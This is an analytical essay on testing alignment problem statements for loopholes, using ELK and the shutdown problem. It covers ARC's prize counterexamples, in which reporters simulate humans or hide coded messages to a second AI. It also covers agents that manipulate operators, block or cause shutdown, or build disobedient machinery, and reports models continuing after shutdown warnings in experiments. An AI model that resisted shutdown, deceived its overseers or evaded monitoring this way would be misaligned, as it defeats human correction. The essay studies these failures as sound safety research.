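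Deleting the loss condition immediately lets in a trivial solution, but nobody has clearly identified anything that deleting the training limit would let in. The limit still matters because a solution too impractical to use wouldn't help much. ARC also kept the limit because ELK may not be a natural sub-problem without it. Anyone who relied on a vast amount of human deliberation to answer the questions would probably have to solve the whole alignment problem along the way.

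If the builder has to limit the computation used in training but not in answering questions, they can move computation from training to answering. For example, the model could answer each question by simulating a research institute that studies the vault for a century, but this would take so long that the thief would be gone before it answered.

The requirement that M⁺ produce its usual outputs before answering closes a loophole. The loss condition applies only when no question is asked, so if M⁺ could see the question first, a builder could put two predictors into one model, a strong one that runs when there is no question and an ignorant one that runs when there is. The strong predictor would achieve the low loss, and the ignorant one would give the answers. The model arguably wouldn't know anything worth hiding about the case, because the strong predictor never ran on it. Under the actual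 wording, the model has already done its normal work on the case before it has to answer.

Letting the builder choose the benchmark would create another loophole. When asked whether there are models whose latent knowledge people fully understand, one of ARC's researchers replied that linear regression has no latent knowledge at all, but that even a three-layer network with only linear operations has some. A builder could therefore choose linear regression and be done. The problem statement describes what to do for a given benchmark, and the worst-case standard requires the method to work whichever benchmark is given. A reader asked whether a solution had to cover nearly arbitrary architectures and a broad variety of questions. ARC said yes, approximately, although a method that worked only for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would be interesting. The reader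 thought these requirements made the problem unsolvable.

Most of the difficulty is in the condition on answers. If it said that M⁺ must not give an answer that humans would judge to be worse than another, the human simulator, which ELK is meant to avoid, would always pass, because it gives the answer that people who saw the video would give. The direct translator, which ELK is meant to produce, would fail whenever it reported tampering that those people can't see. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" makes nearly the same point about training data when it observes that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels" if a person labels the videos.

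Suppose instead that M⁺ must never give an answer when a truer one exists. This requires the model to be omniscient. If an operator thinks of a trick that the predictor also gets wrong, the direct translator will pass on the mistake and fail the condition, even though it leaves nothing out. This wording therefore fails inclusion, and it almost certainly fails solvability too, because no trained model is right about everything people might ask.

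The comparison with another answer is also necessary. If M⁺ only had to avoid answers it knew to be false, it could reply "I can't say" to every question. The actual condition rules out that reply to "Is the diamond still there?" whenever the model knows the diamond is gone, because "no" would be a better answer.

### Keeping to unambiguous questions

Without the word "unambiguously", the breaker could win with questions that have no clear answer. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers believe in miasma (bad air). Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes", since something real was behind the pattern people call miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer "no". But they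 would never accept either case as a counterexample, because the idea of miasma is too vague to support a definite answer and what the AI ought to say is a question for philosophers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls its restricted problem "narrow elicitation". It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was going on. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or mention events that people have no way to ask about.

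Another example shows when an AI's answer counts as wrong. Tiny machines have got into Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number and he says "seven", because one of the machines influenced a neuron. Nobody expects an explanation for this beyond chance, so the AI may call it random. Alice then asks for the capital of France. Bob says "Paris", but only because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered it. Here people do have an explanation in mind, which is that he learned it at school, and an AI that confirms it is unambiguously wrong.

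"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" applies the same test to a whole future. Suppose an AI predicts footage of people living safe and healthy lives. The footage might look like this because they are safe, or because someone has hired actors or put a moving picture in front of the camera. In the last two cases, everything looks normal only because somebody worked hard to make it look normal. The AI must be able to tell people that the ordinary explanation is wrong, but it doesn't have to describe what happened instead. It could even say that the cause is beyond their understanding.

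This restriction makes the statement easier to satisfy, so a solution might relieve less of the concern about alignment. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that it would relieve just as much. They argue that if AI systems can keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. And if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. But they also point out that people's development could go "off the rails" in a vast number of ways without anything looking obviously wrong to those people. They hope to deal with this separately. If they can't, part of the concern would remain even if a model answered every narrow question honestly.

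### The missing definition of knowledge

Even when a question is clear, someone has to decide whether the model knew a better answer. Christiano and colleagues consider the definition of "knowledge" the main part of the problem statement, but they don't have one. Instead, they list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer. A causal formalisation of ELK appeared only in 2026.

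Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and doctored the camera so that it still shows one. The predictor forecasts this footage correctly. Someone asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the model answers "no". Let Z be the fact in question, here the tampering. The features are:

1. The question is clearly about Z, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. The answer given and the better answer are very different.
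3. Z has observable effects that people roughly understand.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases. It would also answer correctly where people can tell what happened, if this lowered its loss.
5. Z matters to the loss, so the best prediction depends on whether there was tampering.
6. Something in the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model gets a lower loss because of it.
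7. In this particular case, and because of that same part of the computation, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would have if "no" had been the better answer.

The example has all seven. It has the last one because, if the thief had taken the diamond and left the camera alone, the footage would have shown an empty pedestal and the model's prediction of a diamond would have been badly wrong.

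The fifth feature is about the task, where keeping track of tampering would help any model predict the footage. The sixth is about this particular model, which might never have learned to do so. The seventh is needed because keeping track of tampering may make no difference in a particular case, even if it usually helps. For example, if the camera is unplugged, the screen will be black whether or not someone has tampered with its software. A model that usually keeps track of tampering gains nothing from doing so here, so there is less reason to think it worked out whether anyone had tampered.

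*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't offer these features as necessary conditions for knowledge. Suppose the AI swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, and someone asks whether the real diamond is on the pedestal. The footage would look the same if it were. On the most obvious reading, the model's prediction would therefore have scored just as well if "yes" had been the right answer, so the case lacks the seventh feature. Yet hardly anyone would doubt that a model that predicted the swap knew about it. The features don't strictly guarantee knowledge either. The report allows that a breaker might describe a case that has all of them in which the model still doesn't seem to have known, and the builder would then have to argue that it didn't. The report doesn't anticipate a formal definition before someone solves the problem, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

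"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that the definition of knowledge hasn't mattered yet, because every approach its authors know of fails in some clear case. A theory of knowledge wouldn't change that result.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also gives an example in which the right answer is exact without any general theory. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. Each familiar object corresponds to a definite pattern of cells. When asked how likely it is that an object is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have the object's pattern there at that time. The human simulator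 reports what people would infer from the counts they would see. The direct translator is obviously the one that reports what the predictor knows, because the predictor's beliefs are just a list of probabilities.

Under this approach, nobody can prove that a solution succeeds. A breaker can refute a proposal with one case in which the model obviously knew better, but a builder would have to prove that no such case exists for any input or question, and "obviously" is too imprecise to use in a proof. A builder might manage a proof for the Game of Life, but it wouldn't apply to a network whose beliefs nobody can identify. The missing definition will also matter more as proposals improve, because the obvious counterexamples will disappear first. In the terms used earlier, S is supposed to be the precisely defined set, but its most important condition here depends on the same kind of judgement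 as R and I. The approach seems reasonable for people who are still discarding proposals, but it gives them no clear way to recognise success.

### The ELK prize

The prize contest let outsiders work with this wording. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning entry had to describe a training strategy that survived every counterexample already on ARC's list, so that a breaker would need to specify something new to defeat it. Such an entry earned $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. It could also pay for entries that were interesting in other ways, such as by clarifying some aspect of the problem. Later entries also had to handle any new counterexamples ARC had published in the comments.

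The list described worlds in which ELK seems especially hard, where the predictor's Bayes net can be arbitrarily larger than the human one, translating between them can take arbitrarily much computation, and simulating a human is comparatively easy. Entrants could either handle all of these conditions at once or argue that some were impossible. ARC also warned entrants that a breaker would usually imagine a model that picks its outputs to minimise whatever loss the entrant proposed. ARC awarded prizes at its own discretion and admitted that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise".

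The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000. The judges said they had made many fuzzy judgement calls and had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

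The main families of proposals, with ARC's replies in brief, were these:

| Proposed strategy | ARC's counterexample |
| --- | --- |
| Reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening | The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick any story that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that would help someone predict what people will believe | The reporter is a human simulator in a form so scrambled that nobody can reuse it |
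| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI | The reporter hides coded messages to the second AI in its answers |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the world changes a little | The predictor may store facts as sentences, so that a tiny change such as adding "not" means a big change in the world |
| Make the reporter rely on only a few of the predictor's internal values | It may take fewer values to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true |
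| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressor simulates a human and throws away everything else |
| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, rerun it, and have people check the other answers | The reporter detects the alteration and gives the answers that a person would expect |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor acquires a new way of thinking, and adding a human simulator for it is easier than adding a translator |
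| Let the predictor hand some work to an AI that reasons in human terms | The predictor describes a fictional world in which that AI ends up doing a useful calculation |

The proposals involving a second AI show how much a counterexample can depend on details. In the simplest counterexample, the reporter varies its phrasing to send information unrelated to what the words mean. Many entrants had anticipated this and restricted the possible answers, or required them to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center then had to assume that the reporter could hide its message in facts that the video leaves open, such as events on the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave these entries full prizes. It was also unsure about its reply to the compression proposals, because the bad compressor might need too much computation to be feasible.

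In nearly all of these counterexamples, the trained model gives answers that it knows are worse. The loss condition decided only a few cases. Some entrants suggested training in simulations, where people would know the right answers because they had built the world. ARC objected that realistic simulations are very hard to build, and that a predictor trained only on them would be worse than one trained on the real world. The same condition counted against a proposal outside the table of families, which was to reward the predictor for using human concepts, since the best predictor might not use them.

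ARC described families of proposals that cover about 90% of the submissions, and no family met the conditions but was useless. This is mild evidence that the problem statement is worded well. But the contest rewarded people for getting past counterexamples to proposals, so they had little reason to look for degenerate solutions. ARC was also both breaker and judge, and one of the conditions it applied depends on judgement.

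The readers' questions are better evidence of how clear the statement is. Several people thought the problem was about guarding a diamond. One suggested attaching a chip that constantly sends a signed signal, and someone replied that a thief could cut off the part with the chip and take the rest. Another asked whether authorised people still needed access to the vault. The formal statement doesn't mention a vault, so these misunderstandings probably came from the example.

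Other questions did expose gaps in the wording. One reader imagined two worlds with identical training data, one where "Is there a diamond in the room?" means what it appears to mean, and another where people use it to ask whether they believe there is one. ARC wanted the model to answer appropriately in each world, and agreed that something in the training loss would have to differ between them. But ARC also said that if the model might reasonably have misunderstood the question, the failure would be ambiguous and the breaker couldn't use it as a counterexample.

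Another reader asked whether the possibility of a bad reporter would still rule out a proposal if a theorem showed that the probability of training one shrinks exponentially as the model grows. Such a model could be retrained until the end of the universe without anyone seeing a failure. The worst-case standard counts only plausible failures, and this one is hard to call plausible. The problem statement doesn't settle the question, because it sets conditions on the trained model without specifying how often training must produce a model that meets them.

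## Searching for solutions that satisfy only the letter

A breaker who goes looking for degenerate solutions, as the entrants in ARC's contest had little reason to do, can try six moves. They run roughly from the quickest to the most laborious:

1. Do nothing, or produce the same output whatever happens.
2. Check whether every possible behaviour would qualify.
3. Set any number that the statement leaves open to an extreme value.
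4. Get another system to perform the forbidden act.
5. Confine the failures to cases that are rare or that the conditions ignore.
6. Find a word that nobody has defined and pick the most convenient meaning.

Automated searches find degenerate solutions without being given a list of them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) mentions a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One evolved circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A person testing a problem statement has to think of such solutions before anyone builds them.

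### The shutdown problem

Soares and his co-authors were worried that an AI with mistaken goals would resist attempts to correct them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, so by default it has a reason to deceive its programmers or disable whatever they use to stop it. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with correction, and they formalised a small piece of this concern. An agent has a shutdown button, and it maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which gives a number to each way that events could go. The programmers have to choose U so that:

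1. the agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button
2. it has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button
3. it has no incentive to press the button or cause someone else to press it
4. it has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands
5. it otherwise maximises U_N, the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals.

The programmers want a button because they expect U_N to contain mistakes. A second function, U_S, rewards shutting down, and the problem is how to combine the two functions. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes another action a₂. Soares and colleagues chose this problem because it is small enough to analyse fully; nobody plans to attach literal buttons to real systems this way.

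### Doing nothing

An agent that switches itself off as soon as anyone starts it meets the first four conditions, because it never resists the button, presses it or builds anything. Only the requirement to maximise U_N excludes it.

It is therefore worth checking how much usefulness a statement demands. If the last condition only required the agent to be of some use, an agent that told the time and refused every other request would pass. Requiring the agent to maximise U_N is much stricter and excludes that agent. But Soares and colleagues found that this requirement conflicts with the condition on building other agents, because an agent that maximises U_N won't give up any U_N to make those agents obedient.

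### Checking whether every behaviour qualifies

Some conditions sound demanding but exclude either nothing or everything. Suppose someone thinks the danger comes from agents that maximise expected utility, and requires a safe AI not to be one. Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so no AI could meet this requirement. The standard example, which appears in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, is a creature that only twitches.

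To construct the function, take any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action after each possible history h. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy picks action a after h, and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, a robot that twitches as its policy dictates scores 100, and it would lose a point each time it did anything else. (If departing from the policy could make the run last longer, the extra steps might earn back the lost point. To prevent this, U can pay nothing at all after the first departure.)

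Zambrano (2005) proved a related result in economics. An analyst who sees only a person's sequence of actions, and knows nothing about their payoffs or beliefs, can explain any sequence as maximising utility. How much the theory of utility maximisation predicts therefore depends on what the analyst knows about the person's situation.

The same construction gives a degenerate solution to the shutdown problem. It starts with a list of what an agent behaving exactly as the programmers wish would do in every situation, and sets U to 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. If the five conditions are compatible, an agent that maximises this U meets them. But nobody could write the list without already knowing how a corrigible agent behaves in every situation, which is what the programmers were trying to find out. The problem statement excludes this solution only because it requires a way to combine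 U_N and U_S, so that restriction is as important as the five conditions.

Shah was replying to coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes act against its own interests. People had taken these arguments to show that advanced AI will pursue goals in the dangerous sense. His critics mostly accept his construction but dispute how much it shows. AI Impacts argues that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. A LessWrong post, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but objects that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Shah thinks people may well build goal-directed systems, but he argues that this conclusion needs a premise about what people build, which the mathematics doesn't provide.

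Requiring that an agent "maximises a utility function" starts to rule out behaviour once the problem statement limits what the function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers functions that depend only on the final state. Suppose an agent can reach final states A and B from either of two starting points, and it goes to A from one and to B from the other. The first choice requires A to be worth at least as much as B, and the second requires the reverse, so the function must rate them equally. This behaviour is therefore ruled out for an agent that prefers one state to the other.

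### Setting open numbers to extreme values

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to give the agent a constant reward c for shutting down if somebody does. The problem statement doesn't specify c, so a breaker tries a very low value and a very high one.

Suppose that the task is worth 10 and that there is a 50% chance of someone pressing the button if the agent leaves it alone. By giving up 1 unit of the task's value, the agent can trick its operators into pressing less often, which lowers the chance to 10%, or into pressing more often, which raises it to 90%. If nobody presses, the agent then gets 9 instead of 10. Its expected utilities are:

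| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to block it | Pay to get it pressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The agent accepts a loss to keep the button unpressed when the reward is 0, and to have itself shut down when the reward is 12. The second failure is dangerous because the button is there for emergencies, and an agent that can't reach it might do something terrible so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general, given an action that involves some loss and makes a press less likely in the first case or more likely in the second.

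A reward of 10 removes both motives. In this example, anything between 7.75 and 10.25 would also work, because the agent would lose more by interfering than it would gain. If it lost only 0.1 by interfering, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. The reward therefore has to be more exact as the agent gets better at manipulating people.

No fixed reward stays right for long, though. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50 from its task, a reward of 10 is much too low, and the agent has a reason to protect itself. After a bad setback, 10 is too high. The LessWrong entry on *utility indifference* similarly notes that scaling the two functions in advance would require the programmers to foresee the best plans the AI will find.

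Utility indifference is a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of "Corrigibility", that replaces the fixed reward with a correction term. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For any first action a₁, the agent's expected utility is now E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not someone presses the button. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and either kind of interference is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. f doesn't depend on the second action, so after a press the agent chooses the one that maximises U_S, which is to shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't accept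 any loss merely to change the chance of a press.

### Getting another system to do it

The correction term controls what the agent does with its own button, so a breaker can ask what the agent might build. In one example from *Corrigibility*, an agent starting a construction project has to write the software that will run the heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machinery halts safely when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra effort.

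Suppose the extra effort of building obedient machinery lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and U_S is 0 if the machinery stops and −1,000 if it keeps going. With obedient machinery, the agent gets 9.99 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the correction term is 9.99 − 0, so the agent still gets 9.99. With disobedient machinery, the agent gets 10 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the correction term is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which cancels the penalty and leaves the agent with 10. The agent therefore builds the disobedient machinery, and would do so even if the penalty were a million.

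Removing the agent's motives to block and to press the button also removes any motive to look after it, so the agent will give up nothing to keep the button working. But the first requirement for a solution in Arbital's *Utility indifference* is that the AI wants to preserve the switch and its effects even if it can modify itself.

Soares and colleagues regard this as the harder of the two problems they found with the technique, because indifference works by compensating the agent for what it loses at shutdown. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" doesn't help either, because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down if asked.

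### Hiding failures where the conditions don't count them

Under the correction term, an action's value depends only on what happens if nobody presses the button. An agent can exploit this by arranging for someone or something to press the button whenever things go badly.

Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. If an arm that pressed the button on heads already existed, the agent would remove it.

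The breaker can make the chance of success as small as they like. If the 10 depended on a lottery ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning, the agent would still value the ticket and the arm together at 10, and it would be shut down 999 times out of 1,000. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that its programmers would press the button. The agent behaves as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. Soares and colleagues think this may be fixable, and suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning about what the agent's actions would cause might work better than conditioning on what it will observe.

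A statement that covers only the situations in training has a similar gap. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about an agent that has learned to behave optimally in every situation it met in training. The agent must now choose between shutting down and continuing in entirely new surroundings. For any reward function that favours shutting down here, we can create another by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. A sufficiently patient agent will then prefer to continue. Both functions fit the training equally well, because neither state came up in it.

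Krakovna and Kramár then assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function compatible with it, and Thorstad rejects this. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one before. He is probably right, and this matters a great deal for predicting what a real system will do. But an agent that resists shutdown can still satisfy the problem statement "Behaves optimally in every training situation", so anyone who relies on that statement needs a separate argument about how training generalises.

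### Choosing a meaning for an undefined word

*Corrigibility* takes U_S as given, but admits that this is unrealistic because "shut down" is difficult to define. An agent on one computer could save its state and turn off the power. Shutdown is harder to define for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of its cranes at once, it may kill someone. If it has to take down what it has put up, parts of it must keep running for days. And if shutting down includes disposing of dangerous materials, an agent could keep working for as long as it could find something to call dangerous.

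Penalties for bad behaviour have the same weakness. If U includes a penalty for deception, an agent that gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to search for ways of influencing their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather have an agent with no reason to search, because it is already a mistake to run a search that would harm you if it succeeded.

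An undefined word can also distort an experiment. Thorstad recounts that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so 88% to 95% of the time. When they were told in a user prompt to comply with shutdown requests, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4.

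A Google DeepMind team then told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. The original definition counted a model that didn't understand the instruction as resisting shutdown. This doesn't show that confusion caused every case, since Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after Schlatter's group made clear that shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

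### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the agent uncertain about what people want, instead of having it balance two known functions. A robot R has a plan. It can bypass the human H and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let H decide whether to switch it off. R cares only about H's utility, which it doesn't know exactly.

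Suppose R thinks the plan is worth 10 to H with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If H always decides correctly, waiting for H to decide is worth 10p, because H stops every bad plan. At p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. R therefore leaves the switch alone without needing a correction term, because H's decision is useful information.

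Extreme values cause problems here too. If H makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting has an expected value of 10p − 10e, which is better than acting only when e is less than 1 − p. At p = 0.6, waiting is better if H is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at p = 0.95, H must be wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot that is sure of its plan never gains by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the opposite extreme, in which the robot is so uncertain that it readily defers but is too inefficient to be useful, much like the agent that does nothing.

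*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which programmers make errors in the set of reward functions a robot considers, and these errors remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with them.) An example from *Corrigibility* shows how this can happen. Programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and they expect to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The AI is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will readily learn which. But no complaint can teach it that drugging people is wrong, because none of the possibilities it considers allows for that.

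This is a counterexample to the statement if the statement assumes that the robot's model is correct, because the concern was about programmers who make mistakes and that assumption excludes them. Carey wants systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works, and he discusses why simple ways of achieving this run into difficulties. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues regard it as a feature that the robot treats a shutdown command as evidence about what the person wants, whereas Carey regards it as a bug. A robot that always obeys will also obey mistaken commands. That is a fair defence of the robot as an assistant, but an emergency stop has to work when the robot's understanding is wrong.

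Even when the models are correct and the human is rational, a robot may avoid shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen when the robot and the human have different information, even though both want the same outcome, and that basic measures one might expect to help sometimes make it worse. The paper argues that this may be a cause for concern even if it seems right for a robot that knows more and wants the same things to avoid shutdown, because the payoffs it maximises may not capture everything the person cares about.

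### Definitions of human control

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt later tried to define the desired behaviour directly, whatever algorithm produces it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) compares their definition, called shutdown instructability, with a looser one of its own, under which an agent counts as not resisting shutdown if it eventually reaches a shutdown state. The looser definition covers a wider range of agents, but the paper acknowledges that such an agent could resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shut down later. Because the definition sets no limit on the delay, a breaker could propose an agent that resists for a century before shutting down.

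Shutdown instructability closes this gap. Among other things, it requires the agent to ensure that a shutdown command arrives whenever the expected utility of not shutting down is negative. The coin-flipping agent could meet a condition about obedience, but this condition also covers whether the right commands get through. An agent that keeps its operators happily misinformed while it does harm therefore fails, even if it would obey any command they gave. The remaining difficulty is what "utility" means. If it means what is really good for people, the definition fits the concern well, but nobody can easily check whether an agent meets it. If it means a function that programmers wrote down, Carey's earlier objection applies again.

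### Thornley's theorems and proposal

Elliott Thornley restated the problem for decision theorists in 2024. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Instead of assuming a utility function, he makes several weaker assumptions about the agent's preferences. For example, he assumes the preferences are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He also assumes that the agent plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself.

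His first theorem, as Thorstad presents it, applies when the agent can raise or lower the chance of a press. If the agent prefers some prospect it foresees with the button unpressed to some prospect with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the press. If its preference goes the other way, it will cause the press. The rows for 0 and 12 in the earlier table are special cases. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, concludes more generally from the three theorems that discriminating between options and being patient, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

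The theorem leaves room for an agent that has no preference either way. Exact indifference is one way to achieve this, but it is fragile. An agent that is indifferent between 10 units from working and 10 from shutting down will prefer working if the amount from working rises by a hundredth of a unit. Thornley instead proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers ten coins in five steps to nine coins in five steps, but has no preference between any five-step history and any two-step one, even if one of them gains a coin. The agent won't spend coins to postpone shutdown, because doing so would leave it with fewer coins at every history length.

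Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds where they collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. They score an agent's usefulness by comparing the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a history of the same length. A breaker can test this measure with a case where the agent can collect one coin in a short history or 100 in a long one. An agent that always picks the short history and collects its one coin gets a perfect usefulness score. It scores poorly on a second measure, neutrality, which rewards choosing each length with equal probability. But even an agent with perfect scores on both measures collects only 50.5 coins on average, when it could have collected 100.

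Thorstad makes this criticism and adds that the loss has no upper limit, because someone can always put more coins in the long history. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins is closer than their measure to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. So agents like these meet Thornley's third condition only if "competently" means "well, for however long the agent happens to run", which is not its ordinary meaning. It could still be worth accepting a less useful agent to get one that leaves its button alone.

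Thornley's three conditions also don't cover other systems. An agent that started a copy of itself without a shutdown button and then shut down promptly when asked would meet the first condition to the letter. The five conditions from 2015 exclude this agent, so the shorter list is easier to satisfy partly because it covers less.

In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proposed putting the shutdown instruction ahead of everything else. Their paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, adds two actions, BLOCK and CAUSE, to a game between a human and a robot. It requires, among other things, that the robot never choose CAUSE when the human doesn't want a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* describes the solution as lexicographic, meaning that no amount of success at a lower-ranked goal can outweigh a higher-ranked one. This ranking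 avoids having to find the exact reward that makes an agent indifferent. But it works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the "transition to a safe state", so someone still has to define what counts as a safe state, for example when a building is half finished.

Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's first theorem describes the situation people worry about. His dog would rather eat what it finds on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so the AI may come to expect better results from shutting down. And if it cares about respecting people's wishes, it will care whether it tampered with the button after being asked to stop, contrary to one of Thornley's assumptions. Thornley had argued that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train.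 Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the AI is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which nobody has shown.

Thorstad's first point depends on the AI interpreting the request correctly, so Carey's objection about faulty models applies to it. His second assumes that training has instilled some respect for people's wishes. Both assumptions may well hold for many systems. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that the theorems support fears of an existential catastrophe, so he narrows the problem to agents that shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to one. An agent that resisted every attempt to stop it from causing smaller disasters would still satisfy his conditions on shutdown.

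## Checking whether the statement asks too much

A statement is too weak if it admits degenerate solutions, and too strict if it excludes the intended solution or is impossible to satisfy. To check whether it is too strict, we can write down the intended solution in the simplest world where the concern arises and test it against each condition. If the solution fails a condition, that condition is probably too strict. If nothing seems to satisfy every condition, we can remove conditions until something does. The conditions that had to be removed are part of the conflict.

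For ELK, Christiano and colleagues did the first part of this with their Bayes nets and the direct translator. They admit in a footnote that they cannot say precisely how the translation should work in general, or even why anyone should expect one to exist. A breaker can ignore this gap by choosing cases where the right translation is obvious, but someone who wants to know whether the problem has a solution cannot ignore it.

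ELK also requires a strategy for training the reporter. The direct translator might exist and meet every condition even if nobody has a reliable way to find it, so the check has to cover both the reporter and the training strategy.

### A world with two variables

One entrant in ARC's prize contest reduced ELK to two yes-or-no variables. Observable is true when a real or fake diamond is present, and Secret is true when there is a fake. The AI can read both variables, but people can read only Observable, and the training data may use only Observable. The intended reporter is easy to write down. It answers "yes" when Observable is true and Secret is false, and "no" otherwise.

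But no training signal favours this reporter, because people give the same label to every case where Observable is true, whether the diamond is real or fake. The entrant concluded that nobody can solve ELK without relaxing one of its assumptions.

A commenter replied that the reduction had removed the structure that gave people hope of a solution. In the SmartVault, the hidden part is a series of events too complicated for people to follow, but they can follow simpler ones. If people can judge three-step plans, a method might learn from those what a theft is and then recognise one in a thirty-step plan. With only two yes-or-no variables, the method has nothing to extrapolate from. The check therefore needs the simplest world that keeps whatever the intended solution relies on.

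The entrant answered that the simplification was meant to show that some assumption must be dropped. This is partly right even in the larger world. The labels on three-step plans fit both a rule about theft and a rule about what people would notice.

### ELK as a causal diagram

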